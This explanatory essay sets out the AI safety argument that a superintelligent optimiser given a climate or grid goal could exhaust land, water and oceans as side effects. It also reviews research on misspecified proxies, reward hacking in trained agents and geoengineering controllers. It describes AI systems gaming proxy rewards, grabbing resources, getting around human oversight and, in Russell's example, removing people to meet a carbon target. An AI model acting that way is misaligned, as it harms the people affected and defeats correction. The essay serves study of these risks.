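# How a superintelligent AI given an energy or climate goal could exhaust resources and alter the biosphere as a side effect

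## What the scenario claims and the terms it uses

In some AI safety thought experiments, a very capable AI is given a harmless-sounding goal, such as running an electricity grid cheaply or lowering the carbon dioxide in the air. In pursuing the goal, the AI damages the resources and living systems that people depend on, because nothing in the goal protects them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, describes the general worry that a superintelligent system could do many tasks better by taking control of physical resources that people would rather use for something else.

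Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the climate version of this scenario on BBC Radio 4 around the time his book *Human Compatible* came out in October 2019. Wells reports the example in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity’s downfall?* People ask a very intelligent climate control system to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial concentration. The system looks for the easiest way to do this, which is to get rid of the people. Russell then imagines a rule against killing anyone. The system can still persuade people to have fewer children, so that after enough generations no one is left.

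The physicist Stephen Hawking had offered an energy version four years earlier, in a Reddit question-and-answer session that Tegmark (2015) reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A teacher of AI had written that the media exaggerate the dangers of AI, and that the real danger is that it may behave unpredictably in unusual cases, like any complex code that is poorly understood. Hawking agreed that the media often get the subject wrong, and wrote that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". In his example, somebody in charge of a hydroelectric project probably has nothing against ants, but will still flood an anthill that stands where the reservoir will go. Hawking did not want humanity to end up in the ants' position.

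### Where the idea comes from

Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, once suggested that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. (AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026 without taking over any resources.) The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the idea its first systematic treatment in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which disputed the assumption that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, used the example of a chess robot that steals resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then supplied much of the vocabulary. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. It also named the instrumental convergence thesis,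 which holds that agents with very different final goals share some instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, which they pursue only because these help with something else. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014 and Russell's in 2019. The latest major statement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They expect everyone on Earth to die if anybody builds a superintelligence with techniques like the current ones. Their account differs from the climate and hydroelectric stories in that sufficiently smart AIs develop goals of their own, so the designers' choice of goal matters much less.

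### The terms

An *objective* is the quantity that designers or users set an AI system to maximize or minimize. Russell's climate system might try to minimize |C − 280|, the gap between the carbon dioxide concentration, C, in parts per million and the preindustrial level of about 280. For a grid controller, the objective might be to minimize the cost of meeting demand or the minutes per year that customers spend without power.

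Both are *proxy objectives*, which stand in for what people want but measure only part of it. People who ask for 280 parts per million want a climate in which they can live and grow food, but |C − 280| includes neither harvests nor the number of people alive. Each of these is an *omitted variable*, something people care about that the objective leaves out. Two plans that end at the same C receive the same score, whether eight billion people are alive at the end or none, so an agent that goes by this score alone is *indifferent* to the population. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, grants that such a machine may well know that its plan causes problems for people, but says these problems are "none of its concern".

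A *side effect* is a change in the world that results from pursuing an objective but that the objective neither rewards nor penalises. Suppose a controller that minimises cost runs a riverside power station at high output during a heatwave. The station returns warm cooling water to the river, which kills fish downstream. If river temperature isn't part of the objective, the fish deaths don't affect the controller's score.

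"Side effect" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech, where it means something incidental to the plan. The deaths of Hawking's ants are a side effect in the ordinary sense because they do not help build the dam. In Russell's example, the disappearance of people is what lowers emissions, but it still counts as a side effect here because the objective measures only the carbon dioxide concentration. Bostrom's 2014 book names two failures that roughly match this difference. EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* explains *perverse instantiation* as satisfying a goal in a way that its programmers did not intend, and *infrastructure profusion* as turning large parts of the accessible universe into infrastructure that serves the goal. Russell's example is a case of perverse instantiation. A grid controller that covered farmland with generators to make blackouts ever rarer would be a small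 case of infrastructure profusion.

A *maximiser* is an agent that always picks the option that scores highest on its objective, and it never treats any score as good enough. A human grid planner stops once supply covers demand with a decent reserve. A maximiser whose goal is to make blackouts as unlikely as possible would add a power line to cut the yearly risk from one in a million to one in two million, then look for the next improvement.

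A finite target may not prevent this. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent cannot be perfectly certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so each further inspection slightly raises its expected score. It keeps testing, and acquiring resources for the tests, as long as no other action scores higher. Likewise, a climate system that had reached 280 parts per million could always build more sensors to confirm the reading. The example assumes that the agent's goal includes no penalty for using extra resources. With even a modest penalty for each new sensor, the climate system would stop building them.

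*Reinforcement learning* means training a system by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Engineers might put a controller in a simulated grid, let it try ways of charging and discharging batteries, and give it a point for every hour without a blackout. Over many runs, the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned points. Russell notes that the algorithms are completely general and accept any reward signal. The same procedure would work on a reward that left out the river, and nothing in the mathematics would show the omission. The finished system can also pursue a goal that differs from the reward the engineers chose, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares put so little trust in a well-chosen goal.

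A *superintelligence* is an AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work, including planning and engineering. A program that only forecasts wind power better than any meteorologist does not qualify, but one that could also design the turbines, win the contracts and plan the construction better than any team of people would come closer. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which does not imply good judgement about which ends are worth having.

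### What the scenario is not

Deliberate misuse is a different problem because the harm is intended. If a saboteur directs an AI to black out a city, the remedy is to stop the saboteur from using the AI or to isolate it from the grid. In the scenario, the operators mean well and the AI does what they set it to do, so screening users for bad intentions would not prevent the harm.

The AI also doesn't have to hate anyone or crave power. Russell argues that self-preservation and the acquisition of resources arise as subgoals of whatever objective people build in, with no emotion behind them. He was answering the psychologist Steven Pinker, who objected that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, which is a fair criticism of films about vengeful robots. Nate Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if an AI does not care about people at all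 and uses the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

A third confusion is with the electricity and water that data centres use today, which does real damage in places. The Nation describes power-hungry data centres as the newest excuse for building gas infrastructure on the US Gulf Coast, an earlier one being Europe's break with Russian gas. But companies order the power, utilities build the plants and regulators can refuse the permits. No AI chooses to burn the gas, and the same power use would do the same harm if the computers were streaming films. In the scenario, the AI consumes resources to carry out its own plan, though running the AI itself might take very little electricity.

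### The argument in five premises

The thought experiments compress a fairly long argument. Written out, it has five premises:

1. The objective omits something vital to people.
2. The agent does not supply the missing limit itself.
3. More resources serve the objective, past the point at which taking them does harm.
4. Harmful amounts are physically reachable.
5. The agent has enough *control authority*, meaning physical, financial and institutional levers that it can operate without a person approving each use, and nobody stops it in time.

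The outcome requires all five premises, and each can fail separately. The first fails if designers specify everything people need. Russell's rule against killing shows how hard that is, since an AI that follows it could still look for ways to lower birth rates. The second premise fails if the AI interprets instructions as a competent contractor would. A contractor hired to cut a town's emissions knows, without being told, not to do it by getting rid of the residents.

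The third premise is conditional. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that if the goal is to play good chess, and more resources help with that, then the player should try to get more. If the goal is steady voltage, more resources may stop helping after a few large batteries. Yudkowsky and Soares think the condition holds for most goals. In *Wouldn’t AI only care about the digital realm?*, a page of their book's online supplement, they point out that evolution gave humans no particular interest in what lies a hundred metres underground, yet humans dig giant pit mines because so many of the things they want contain metal. Russell's climate system fits the third premise only loosely, because it harms people by removing them, whereas Hawking's engineer harms the ants by taking their ground. To cover the climate system, the premise has to be that the harmful step, whatever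 it is, serves the objective.

The fourth premise depends on how much more land, water, metal and heat a project would have to use before it did serious harm, and how quickly anyone could build the machinery to use it. The fifth depends on institutions as much as on the AI. A grid controller that can open circuit breakers and bid in the power market has some control authority, but it cannot dam a river unless somebody gives it the money and permits or it finds a way to get them. Bostrom's 2014 argument makes a large assumption about this premise. In John Danaher's summary for the IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, a minor error in the goal can become a catastrophe because the superintelligence already has a decisive advantage over every other intelligence. Without that advantage, an operator might notice the same error and correct it.

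The scenario needs five premises to hold together, so it is less likely than any one of them. Its probability is that of the first premise, times that of the second given the first, and so on. If each of these probabilities is 90 per cent, the product is about 59 per cent. If each is 50 per cent, it is about 3 per cent. These figures only illustrate the multiplication, and it is less reassuring than it may seem, for two reasons. First, a single cause can change the probability of several premises at once. Better engineering ability brings larger amounts within reach and may also win an AI more control authority, though it may help the AI to understand what people left unsaid, which would weaken the second premise. Second, the calculation is for one system. If people deploy thousands, the outcome occurs if all five premises hold for any one of them.

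A review of the 2025 book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, divides the book's case in a similar way. It calls the central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align an AI with human aims, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anybody builds the first superhuman system. The first question covers roughly the same ground as the first two premises, and the second roughly the same ground as the last two. The third bears mostly on the fifth premise, because a run of smaller accidents with weaker systems would warn operators and give them some practice in stopping them.

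## Objectives that leave out something people need

Russell has stated the first premise in general form. When a system optimises a function of several variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad.

Suppose that an AI with a climate goal can raise its score slightly by diverting a little river water. If it is built to maximise that score, it will keep diverting water until the river is dry or more water no longer helps. It will not stop because the river is low, since the river's level does not affect the score. It will do the same to any other variable that the score omits, if changing that variable raises the score.

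A variable left out of an AI's objective is safe if changing it would not help the AI meet that objective. For example, a climate objective omits the colour of the control-room walls, but repainting them would not affect carbon dioxide. Omitted variables that the AI does change can be pushed to a high extreme as well as to zero. In Stephen Hawking's example, an engineer running a hydroelectric project floods an anthill, which leaves the ants with far too much water.

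### A planner with 100 units of land and water

Suppose that a planner divides 100 units of land and water between emission cuts (forests that absorb carbon, crops for fuel), food and river flow. Call the three amounts e, f and r. People need all three, and the true value of a division is

V = ln e + ln f + ln r,

where ln is the natural logarithm. With this formula, going from 1 unit of food to 2 adds as much value as going from 40 to 80, and value falls without limit as any of the three approaches zero. That suits things people cannot live without. The designers, however, tell the planner to maximise e alone. It starts with 10 units for emission cuts and takes what it needs equally from food and river flow.

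| Emission cuts (the proxy) | Food | River flow | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 45 | 9.92 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 10.37 |
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 10.52 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 10.09 |
| 80 | 10 | 10 | 8.99 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 7.72 |
| 98 | 1 | 1 | 4.58 |
| 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00 |
| 99.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 |

True value rises until each use has a third of the total, then falls, returning to its starting level at about 65 units of emission cuts. Up to that point people are better off than at the start, so an observer could reasonably conclude that the proxy works. Most of the damage comes at the very end. Between 98 and 99.98 units, the proxy improves by 2 per cent while true value drops by more than nine points, nearly as much as its starting value.

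### When the collapse is guaranteed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this pattern must occur. The world in their model has L attributes that a person wants more of. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and raising any attribute uses up some of a shared allowance, like the 100 units above. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that covers only J of the L attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step, raising the proxy until it is as high as the constraint allows, or continuing to raise it if there is no maximum.

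Their first theorem, which is close to Russell's statement, is that every omitted attribute ends at its floor if the process settles down. The proof is by contradiction. If river flow had settled above its floor, the robot could still take a little more water, use the freed allowance to cut emissions and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

The two researchers point out that ending at the floor may be harmless. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which true utility must end up below any chosen level. Several of these conditions are built into the model, and the result is not guaranteed if any condition is missing.

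The decline depends on four conditions. First, the omitted attribute and the proxy must share a constraint. If the attribute uses nothing that the proxy needs, as with the control-room walls, the robot gains nothing by reducing it. Second, the proxy must keep rising with more of whatever it counts, which rules out a goal such as steady voltage. Third, the robot must optimise all the way, because a planner that stopped at 60 units would leave people better off than before. Fourth, the proxy must stay fixed, because the decline need not happen if people can revise the proxy in time.

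The fifth condition requires that, for any level of utility to people, the set of possible states that are at least that good is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This can fail, for example, when a saver has three accounts that pay the same interest. Software that maximised the balance of the first account would empty the other two, but the saver would be exactly as rich as before. The planner's collapse would likewise disappear if true value were simply the sum e + f + r, which is 100 at every stage.

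Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility that a little more of it adds, divided by the amount of the shared allowance that increase uses. In the planner example, the sensitivity of food is 1/f, so a little more land for food adds ten times as much utility when food has 5 units as when it has 50. If returns diminish so that every sensitivity shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows, then compactness follows, given two technical assumptions about how costs and benefits add up.

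Finally, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. If geography or law kept food and river flow from falling below 15 units each, the planner would stop at 70 units of emission cuts and a true value of 9.66, only slightly worse than the start. The phrase "without limit" in the theorem depends on floors that can be arbitrarily low. Real losses do have a limit, but losses of food and water would be catastrophic well before they reached it.

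Under these conditions, choosing different attributes for the proxy does not solve the problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy covers only two of the four. Whichever two they choose, true utility eventually falls below its starting level.

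### Experiments with trained agents

The theorem describes an ideal optimiser. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for the same effect in agents trained by reinforcement learning. They used four simulated environments: highway traffic with some self-driving cars, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For these they defined nine proxies, each a flawed version of a stated true reward. They trained agents with neural networks of different sizes on the proxies, then scored them on the true rewards. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

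One of the COVID-19 proxies counts health and economic effects but leaves out the political effects that the true reward also includes. Each day the agent raises, lowers or keeps the level of social-distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the version of this environment that Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) use in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, the missing political term has a weight of 10, the same as infections. Larger networks learned to impose restrictions early, before there were clear signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the policy scored well on the proxy, but Pan and colleagues note that strict rules without visible illness may cause public unrest.

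In the traffic environment, one proxy measured average speed instead of commuting time. Smaller networks let a self-driving car merge onto the highway. Larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

Five of the nine proxies led to a fall in true reward. In four of those five the fall was sudden, with a change in behaviour at some threshold of network size, so the results from smaller networks gave little warning. In some environments, longer training, finer control or better observations also lowered the true reward. But in one version of Riverraid, where the proxy rewarded a plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better and also collected more of the game's own points.

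The kind of flaw seems to have mattered. Four of the proxies counted the right things but weighted them wrongly, and only one of these led to a fall. The other five dropped a quantity, swapped it for another or measured it in only part of the environment, and four of them led to a fall. Nine cases are too few to establish a rate, but the pattern fits the theory that giving a variable too little weight is safer than leaving it out.

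Most of these proxies would have passed a simple check for correlation with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of each trained agent and found it strongly positive in most cases, including some where the true reward fell. The definition of correlation that Liu and colleagues use helps explain this, because it covers only the situations that some existing, ordinary policy encounters. In other situations, the proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount, and a strong optimiser may enter those situations if the proxy score is higher there.

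In more recent work on the same environments, Liu and colleagues tried to fix this problem by training an agent against the worst of all the rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy, so that it cannot rely on the proxy being right in unfamiliar situations. Their agents had better worst-case scores than those trained with the earlier method they built on. In one variant, they gave the agent a list of the features that make up the reward. This variant did best against the worst reward built from that list, but its performance declined when the evaluation added features missing from the list, while the version without a list lost very little.

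*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) offers the most encouraging evidence for designers. Its method lets an agent optimise the faulty proxy, compares the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, and learns a correction from preferences between the two. In all four environments tested, which include traffic, COVID-19 and insulin, agents trained on the repaired rewards outperformed the reference policy. Correcting the reward for only a few kinds of step can be enough. However, the preferences came from a program that already had the true reward, so they accounted for the variable the proxy omitted. The method also requires the faulty agent to act before anyone can object, which is harmless in a simulator but may not be in the real world. In the insulin environment, agents eventually got worse when they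 were trained on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair.

These experiments show two scores diverging under optimisation, and the experimenter decides which one is "true". In the insulin environment, Pan and colleagues made the cost of treatment the true reward and the patient's health risk the proxy. Larger networks lowered the risk further, but the insulin they used cost more than the avoided hospital visits saved, and this counted as the failure. Both later teams made health risk the true reward and cost the proxy, so the failure became neglecting the patient.

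The evidence outside these benchmarks is broader but less controlled. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, 16 of them newly documented, from the work of over 100 researchers. Some are triumphs, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol. In others, systems got around human oversight in a physical manipulation task, or sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to feign success. The cases were chosen because they were surprising, so they cannot show how common such behaviour is, though they come from several subfields of machine learning. The paper also argues that large models trained on internet data still have these problems and can make them worse. Experiments on language models test this claim more directly.

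### Can designers simply list more variables?

Anyone who saw the planner's table would add food and river flow to the objective, and the collapse would disappear. When designers see a bad result, they routinely add a term and train again.

Adding only some of the missing attributes to the proxy helps, but only partly. Suppose the designers add food but forget the river, so the proxy becomes ln e + ln f. The planner now keeps emission cuts and food equal and drains the river for both. With 1 unit of river flow left, true value is 7.80, much better than the 4.58 it reached when the proxy omitted both food and river flow and each was down to 1 unit. But true value still falls without limit as the last unit is drained. In the theorem, too, omitting a single attribute can be enough to cause this.

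How long would a complete list have to be? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, answer in bits of information. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, which designers fix before the agent learns about its environment. A designer might describe one safe outcome, but the agent may find that it cannot bring that outcome about, so the designer needs a second, a third and so on. The information needed is at least

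(1/p) × D.

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome, averaged over the ways the world might be. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. They suggest that, for an AI that writes software for an electricity company, describing one outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

That estimate is open to question. Describing one outcome in full may take terabytes, but picking out some safe outcome takes far less if safe outcomes are fairly common. In the simplest version of their model, suppose that one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a billion is attainable, and the agent must reach a safe one at least half the time. The bound is about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte, far less than the text used to train a large language model. If only one outcome in a billion billion is attainable, the bound rises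 to half a billion gigabytes. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that a world without rivers is bad reveals nothing about a world without lakes. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value. They argue that the number of groups a designer must cover could still be enormous. But human requirements generalise much further than these groups do. The single requirement "everyone has enough clean water" rules out a vast number of outcomes. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument against specifying outcomes one by one than against a short list of broad requirements.

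Such a list might not need to include everything people like. If river flow had only a hundredth of the weight of food, draining the river from 1 unit to a billionth of a unit would lower true value by about 0.2, compared with more than 20 when the weights are equal. Leaving out a minor amenity therefore does little harm, even under extreme optimisation. Omitting necessities does the most harm, and people could probably name most of those, such as food, water, breathable air and a tolerable climate.

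Turning these names into numbers is harder, because each number is only a proxy for what people need. "Food" might be measured in tonnes of grain, which a planner could increase by growing varieties that nobody can eat. "A tolerable climate" might be measured by average temperature, which aerosols could lower while the oceans kept acidifying.

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the harm from optimising an imperfect measure depends on how often there are very large gaps between the measure and the goal it stands for. The highest-scoring plans are still good if such gaps are rare enough, but if they are more common, choosing those plans mostly selects for error. In the weak form of the law, further optimisation is useless, and in the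 strong form it makes things worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly says that as optimisation continues, the selected cases are increasingly those in which the gap dwarfs the goal.

Earlier proofs assumed that the size of the gap between the measure and the goal is independent of the goal, which is unlikely for something like food. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. Dropping the assumption made no difference when extreme values of both the goal and the gap were rare, but they constructed a case with larger gaps in which too much optimisation does harm. Designers therefore can't rely on average accuracy. A measure of food that is right to within 1 per cent for nearly every plan can still fail badly if a few bad plans score very highly on it, and a more capable planner is more likely to find those plans.

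Designers do not have to get the list right the first time, though. In another part of their model, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time listing the attributes that are then most sensitive. They prove that this can keep improving true utility until the most sensitive attributes are about equally sensitive, even though no single proxy is complete. The proof requires that the robot waste nothing and change the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. If the planner in the example shifts one unit a year, people have about 31 years after the best division before they are worse off than at the start, but only about 31 hours if it shifts one unit an hour.

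## Climate goals: temperature, carbon dioxide and ocean acidity

Anyone who gave an AI a climate goal would probably state it as a number, such as the average temperature of the planet, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air or the acidity of the sea. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions helps with all three, but an optimiser may find a quicker way to improve only one. The side effects depend on which number it is told to improve.

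### Temperature

Stratospheric aerosol injection would probably be the quickest way to cool the planet, though it would not remove any carbon dioxide. It copies the effect of large volcanic eruptions. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where the gas turns into fine droplets that reflect a little sunlight back to space. The droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so the flights would have to continue for as long as people wanted the cooling.

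Soldatenko and Yusupov (2017), in *On the Application of Optimal Control Theory to Climate Engineering*, used a very simple model to study how an optimiser could meet a temperature goal. The model represented the whole planet by a single temperature, and they looked for aerosol injections that would return it to its 2020 level in 2100. Many injection schedules can do this. The optimal one takes the least effort, which they measured by squaring the reflectivity of the aerosol layer and adding it up over the 80 years.

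In Soldatenko and Yusupov's high-emissions scenario, the planet would warm by 3.8°C between 2020 and 2100 without aerosols. The optimal schedule uses almost no aerosol for decades, then increases the amount exponentially. It starts late because cooling in the model fades with a time constant of about five and a half years, so an injection in 2040 would do practically nothing for the temperature in 2100. By their equations, the planet is about 2.8°C warmer in the mid-2080s than in 2020, and nearly all the cooling comes in the last 15 years. Soldatenko and Yusupov call this "overheating". The objective doesn't penalise it because it covers only the effort and the final temperature. A limit on the temperature in every year would rule it out.

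The same equations give a rough idea of what would happen if the injections suddenly stopped in 2100. The aerosols would be masking 3.8°C of warming by then, and more than 3°C of it would appear within about ten years. The real planet would warm more slowly, because the model includes only the top 75 metres of the ocean. Farmers and ecosystems would still have much less time to adapt than under ordinary warming, and operators who found a fault in the system could not safely switch it off.

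A global average also leaves out where the cooling happens, which affects where rain falls. Haywood, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Asymmetric forcing from stratospheric aerosols impacts Sahelian rainfall*, used a climate model to simulate injecting 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year into one hemisphere from 2020 to 2070. The planet cooled by 0.7 to 0.8°C either way, but rainfall in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, depended on the hemisphere. Without injection, the Sahel had below-normal rain in 11 of the 50 years. Northern injection raised this to 44 years, and southern injection lowered it to one.

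The tropical rain belt moves away from whichever hemisphere is cooler, so cooling the north pulls the rain south of the Sahel. In the simulation of northern injection, plant growth there fell by 60 to 100 per cent. Southern injection made the Sahel greener but greatly reduced rain and vegetation in north-eastern Brazil. These results come from one model, but the historical record gives them some support. Haywood and colleagues removed long-term trends from the record and found that three of the four driest Sahel summers between 1900 and 2010 followed large northern eruptions, those of Katmai in Alaska in 1912 and El Chichón in Mexico in 1982.

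An agent that considered only the global average would score the two plans almost equally. A small difference in cost, such as cheaper airfields in the north, could then determine whether the Sahel had a 50-year drought. The drought of the 1970s to 1990s killed up to 250,000 people there and created 10 million refugees.

Climate researchers usually give the controllers in their simulations three temperature targets: the global mean, the difference between the two hemispheres and the difference between the equator and the poles. *Kicking the Can Down the Road* (Brody, Visioni and colleagues, 2024) used such a controller to adjust sulphur dioxide injections at four latitudes once a year. The surface temperature stayed near its target, and the rain belt stayed roughly where it was, whereas it moved south in simulations without injection. But total rainfall, which was not a target, fell below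 its 2015–2035 level, and the deep ocean kept warming. With a ten-year delay in starting injections, the controller needed about 20 per cent more sulphur dioxide to reach the same temperature, because the Earth had absorbed extra heat in the meantime.

Meeting the three targets doesn't protect West Africa either. *Impact of stratospheric aerosol geoengineering on meteorological droughts in West Africa* examined simulations in which aerosol injections held the same three temperatures steady. Droughts there became more intense than under high emissions without aerosols, mainly because a smaller temperature difference between land and sea weakened the monsoon. *Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosols impacts on West African monsoon precipitation using GeoMIP Models* estimated the loss of summer monsoon rain at 3.7 per cent in West Africa and up to 17.4 per cent in the northern Sahel.

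### What happens when the temperature goal has more detail

Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, effectively ran a direct test of the omitted-variable problem. They warmed the sea surface in a model by 4°C and used an optimiser to cool five bands of ocean, aiming to bring land temperatures back to normal. They tried two objectives, neither of which included rainfall. The first used only the average land temperature. The second also penalised differences from place to place, so that a region that was too hot could not cancel out one that was too cold.

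Both optimisers removed a similar share of the warming on land, about 92 per cent for the second. The first concentrated its cooling on the equator, under the tropical rain belt. The warmed climate had too much rain there, and the optimiser replaced the excess with a shortage of about the same size. The second optimiser, which had the more detailed objective, made the error in equatorial rainfall almost ten times smaller and returned evaporation and humidity nearly to normal. This took about 10 per cent more cooling effort, which helps explain why an optimiser with the cruder goal would not choose it.

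When Dubey and colleagues gave the average-temperature goal to two other climate models, one of them built entirely from machine learning, the optimiser again favoured the equator. The set-up is artificial because it changes the sea temperature directly, without any aerosols, and leaves out the ocean's response. Still, the result is encouraging for designers, because rain depends so closely on the pattern of temperature that a good enough temperature goal protected it even though rain was not part of the goal. An objective may therefore not need a separate term for everything it should protect, provided that whatever it leaves out is physically linked to what it includes.

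Ocean acidity is not tied to temperature in this way. Seawater absorbs part of the carbon dioxide that people emit and becomes more acidic, which makes it harder for corals and shellfish to build their skeletons and shells. Reflecting sunlight does not reduce this acidification, as Cavraro (2024) points out in *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications*. If aerosols were cheaper than clean energy, an agent with any temperature goal, however detailed, could let emissions rise and keep adding aerosols.

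*Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem* (Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold, 2019) proposed training an agent to control the injections. Earlier simulations had suggested that crude injection could be catastrophic for some regions and might lead to conflict between states. The agent would choose amounts for 73 bands of latitude, and its reward would penalise the worst regional changes in rainfall and temperature. An agent rewarded for the average result could accept a ruined harvest in one country in exchange for slightly better weather in many others, but a penalty on the worst region removes that option. The proposal did not include a trained agent, so it's unclear how well this would have worked, and the reward still left out ocean acidity.

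In *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Quan, Koll and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to control solar geoengineering in a climate model where carbon dioxide had suddenly doubled. Each month, the agent set the amount of aerosol in seven latitude bands. The reward subtracted points for departures from the present climate, both in temperature and in rainfall minus evaporation. In one task, the total reward for a 30-year run rose from about −400 to −99 after 34 training runs. A perfect match would score zero. The agent also learned on its own that the best strategy depends on when the injections begin.

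The climate varies from year to year even without any warming, and an agent could raise its score by suppressing this natural variation. Quan and colleagues anticipated this and scored five-year averages, and the trained agent left the variation roughly as it was. But the reward also averages around each circle of latitude before measuring the error, so extra rain in southern India could cancel out a drought in the Sahel, which lies at about the same latitude. That would matter a great deal in an objective for a real system, though not in an early demonstration in a simplified model.

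### Carbon dioxide

A concentration target is a better proxy than a temperature target, because lowering carbon dioxide in the air also reduces warming and, in most cases, acidification. But meeting it could require removing a large amount of carbon. The air contains about 430 parts per million of carbon dioxide, 150 more than before industrialisation, and each part per million corresponds to about 2.1 billion tonnes of carbon. A system that had to reach 280 would need to remove roughly 320 billion tonnes, and more in practice because, as Cavraro notes, the ocean and land would release some of the carbon they have absorbed.

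Cutting energy use is the simplest route, but it mainly stops the carbon dioxide concentration from rising further. In 2020 the pandemic reduced fossil-fuel emissions by about 5 per cent, at great economic cost, and the concentration still went up. Even if all emissions ended tomorrow, a large part of the excess carbon dioxide would remain for centuries. This is a problem for Russell's radio example, because a system that got rid of everyone would stop new emissions but still have to remove the old carbon from the air.

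A sudden cut in fossil fuel use could nevertheless do enormous harm. Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and nitrogen fertiliser, most of it made from natural gas or coal, supports nearly half of the world's population. An agent that shut down supplies before replacements were ready could cause famine within a year or two, while the carbon dioxide concentration had barely changed.

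*Ocean fertilisation* removes carbon by feeding plankton. In parts of the ocean plankton lack iron, and adding some makes them bloom. When they die, some of their carbon sinks, and bacteria in deeper water consume it, using up dissolved oxygen. At the usual ratio of about 1.4 molecules of oxygen per atom of carbon, disposing of 320 billion tonnes of carbon would take about a sixth of all the oxygen dissolved in the sea. For comparison, the ocean has lost about 2 per cent of its oxygen since 1960. The loss would be greatest beneath the blooms, where some waters might no longer support any fish.

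Iron alone probably couldn't remove so much carbon, because the plankton would run out of other nutrients first. This limits the drop in oxygen, but currents would carry fewer nutrients to other fishing grounds. The sunken carbon also turns back into carbon dioxide and makes the deep water more acidic. An objective that measures only the air would not count these changes in the ocean.

Converting land to forest can reduce food production, which is a more familiar harm. If new forest stores 150 tonnes of carbon per hectare, storing 320 billion tonnes would require about 2.1 billion hectares, a third more than all the cropland in the world. Pasture covers about twice as much land as crops do, so a planner whose goal included food production could start with poor grazing land and stop well short of the target. A planner that counted only carbon would choose the places where trees grow fastest,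 and many of those are good farmland. Like the planner with 100 units of land and water, it would take land from food production whenever another use served its goal better.

Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it underground would use far less land. But at about 2,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne, removing all the excess carbon dioxide would take about 13 years of the world's energy supply. An agent could spread that over a century without much harm. If the objective rewarded speed, the agent would have a reason to take energy from other users or to combine all these methods at once.

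### Ocean acidity

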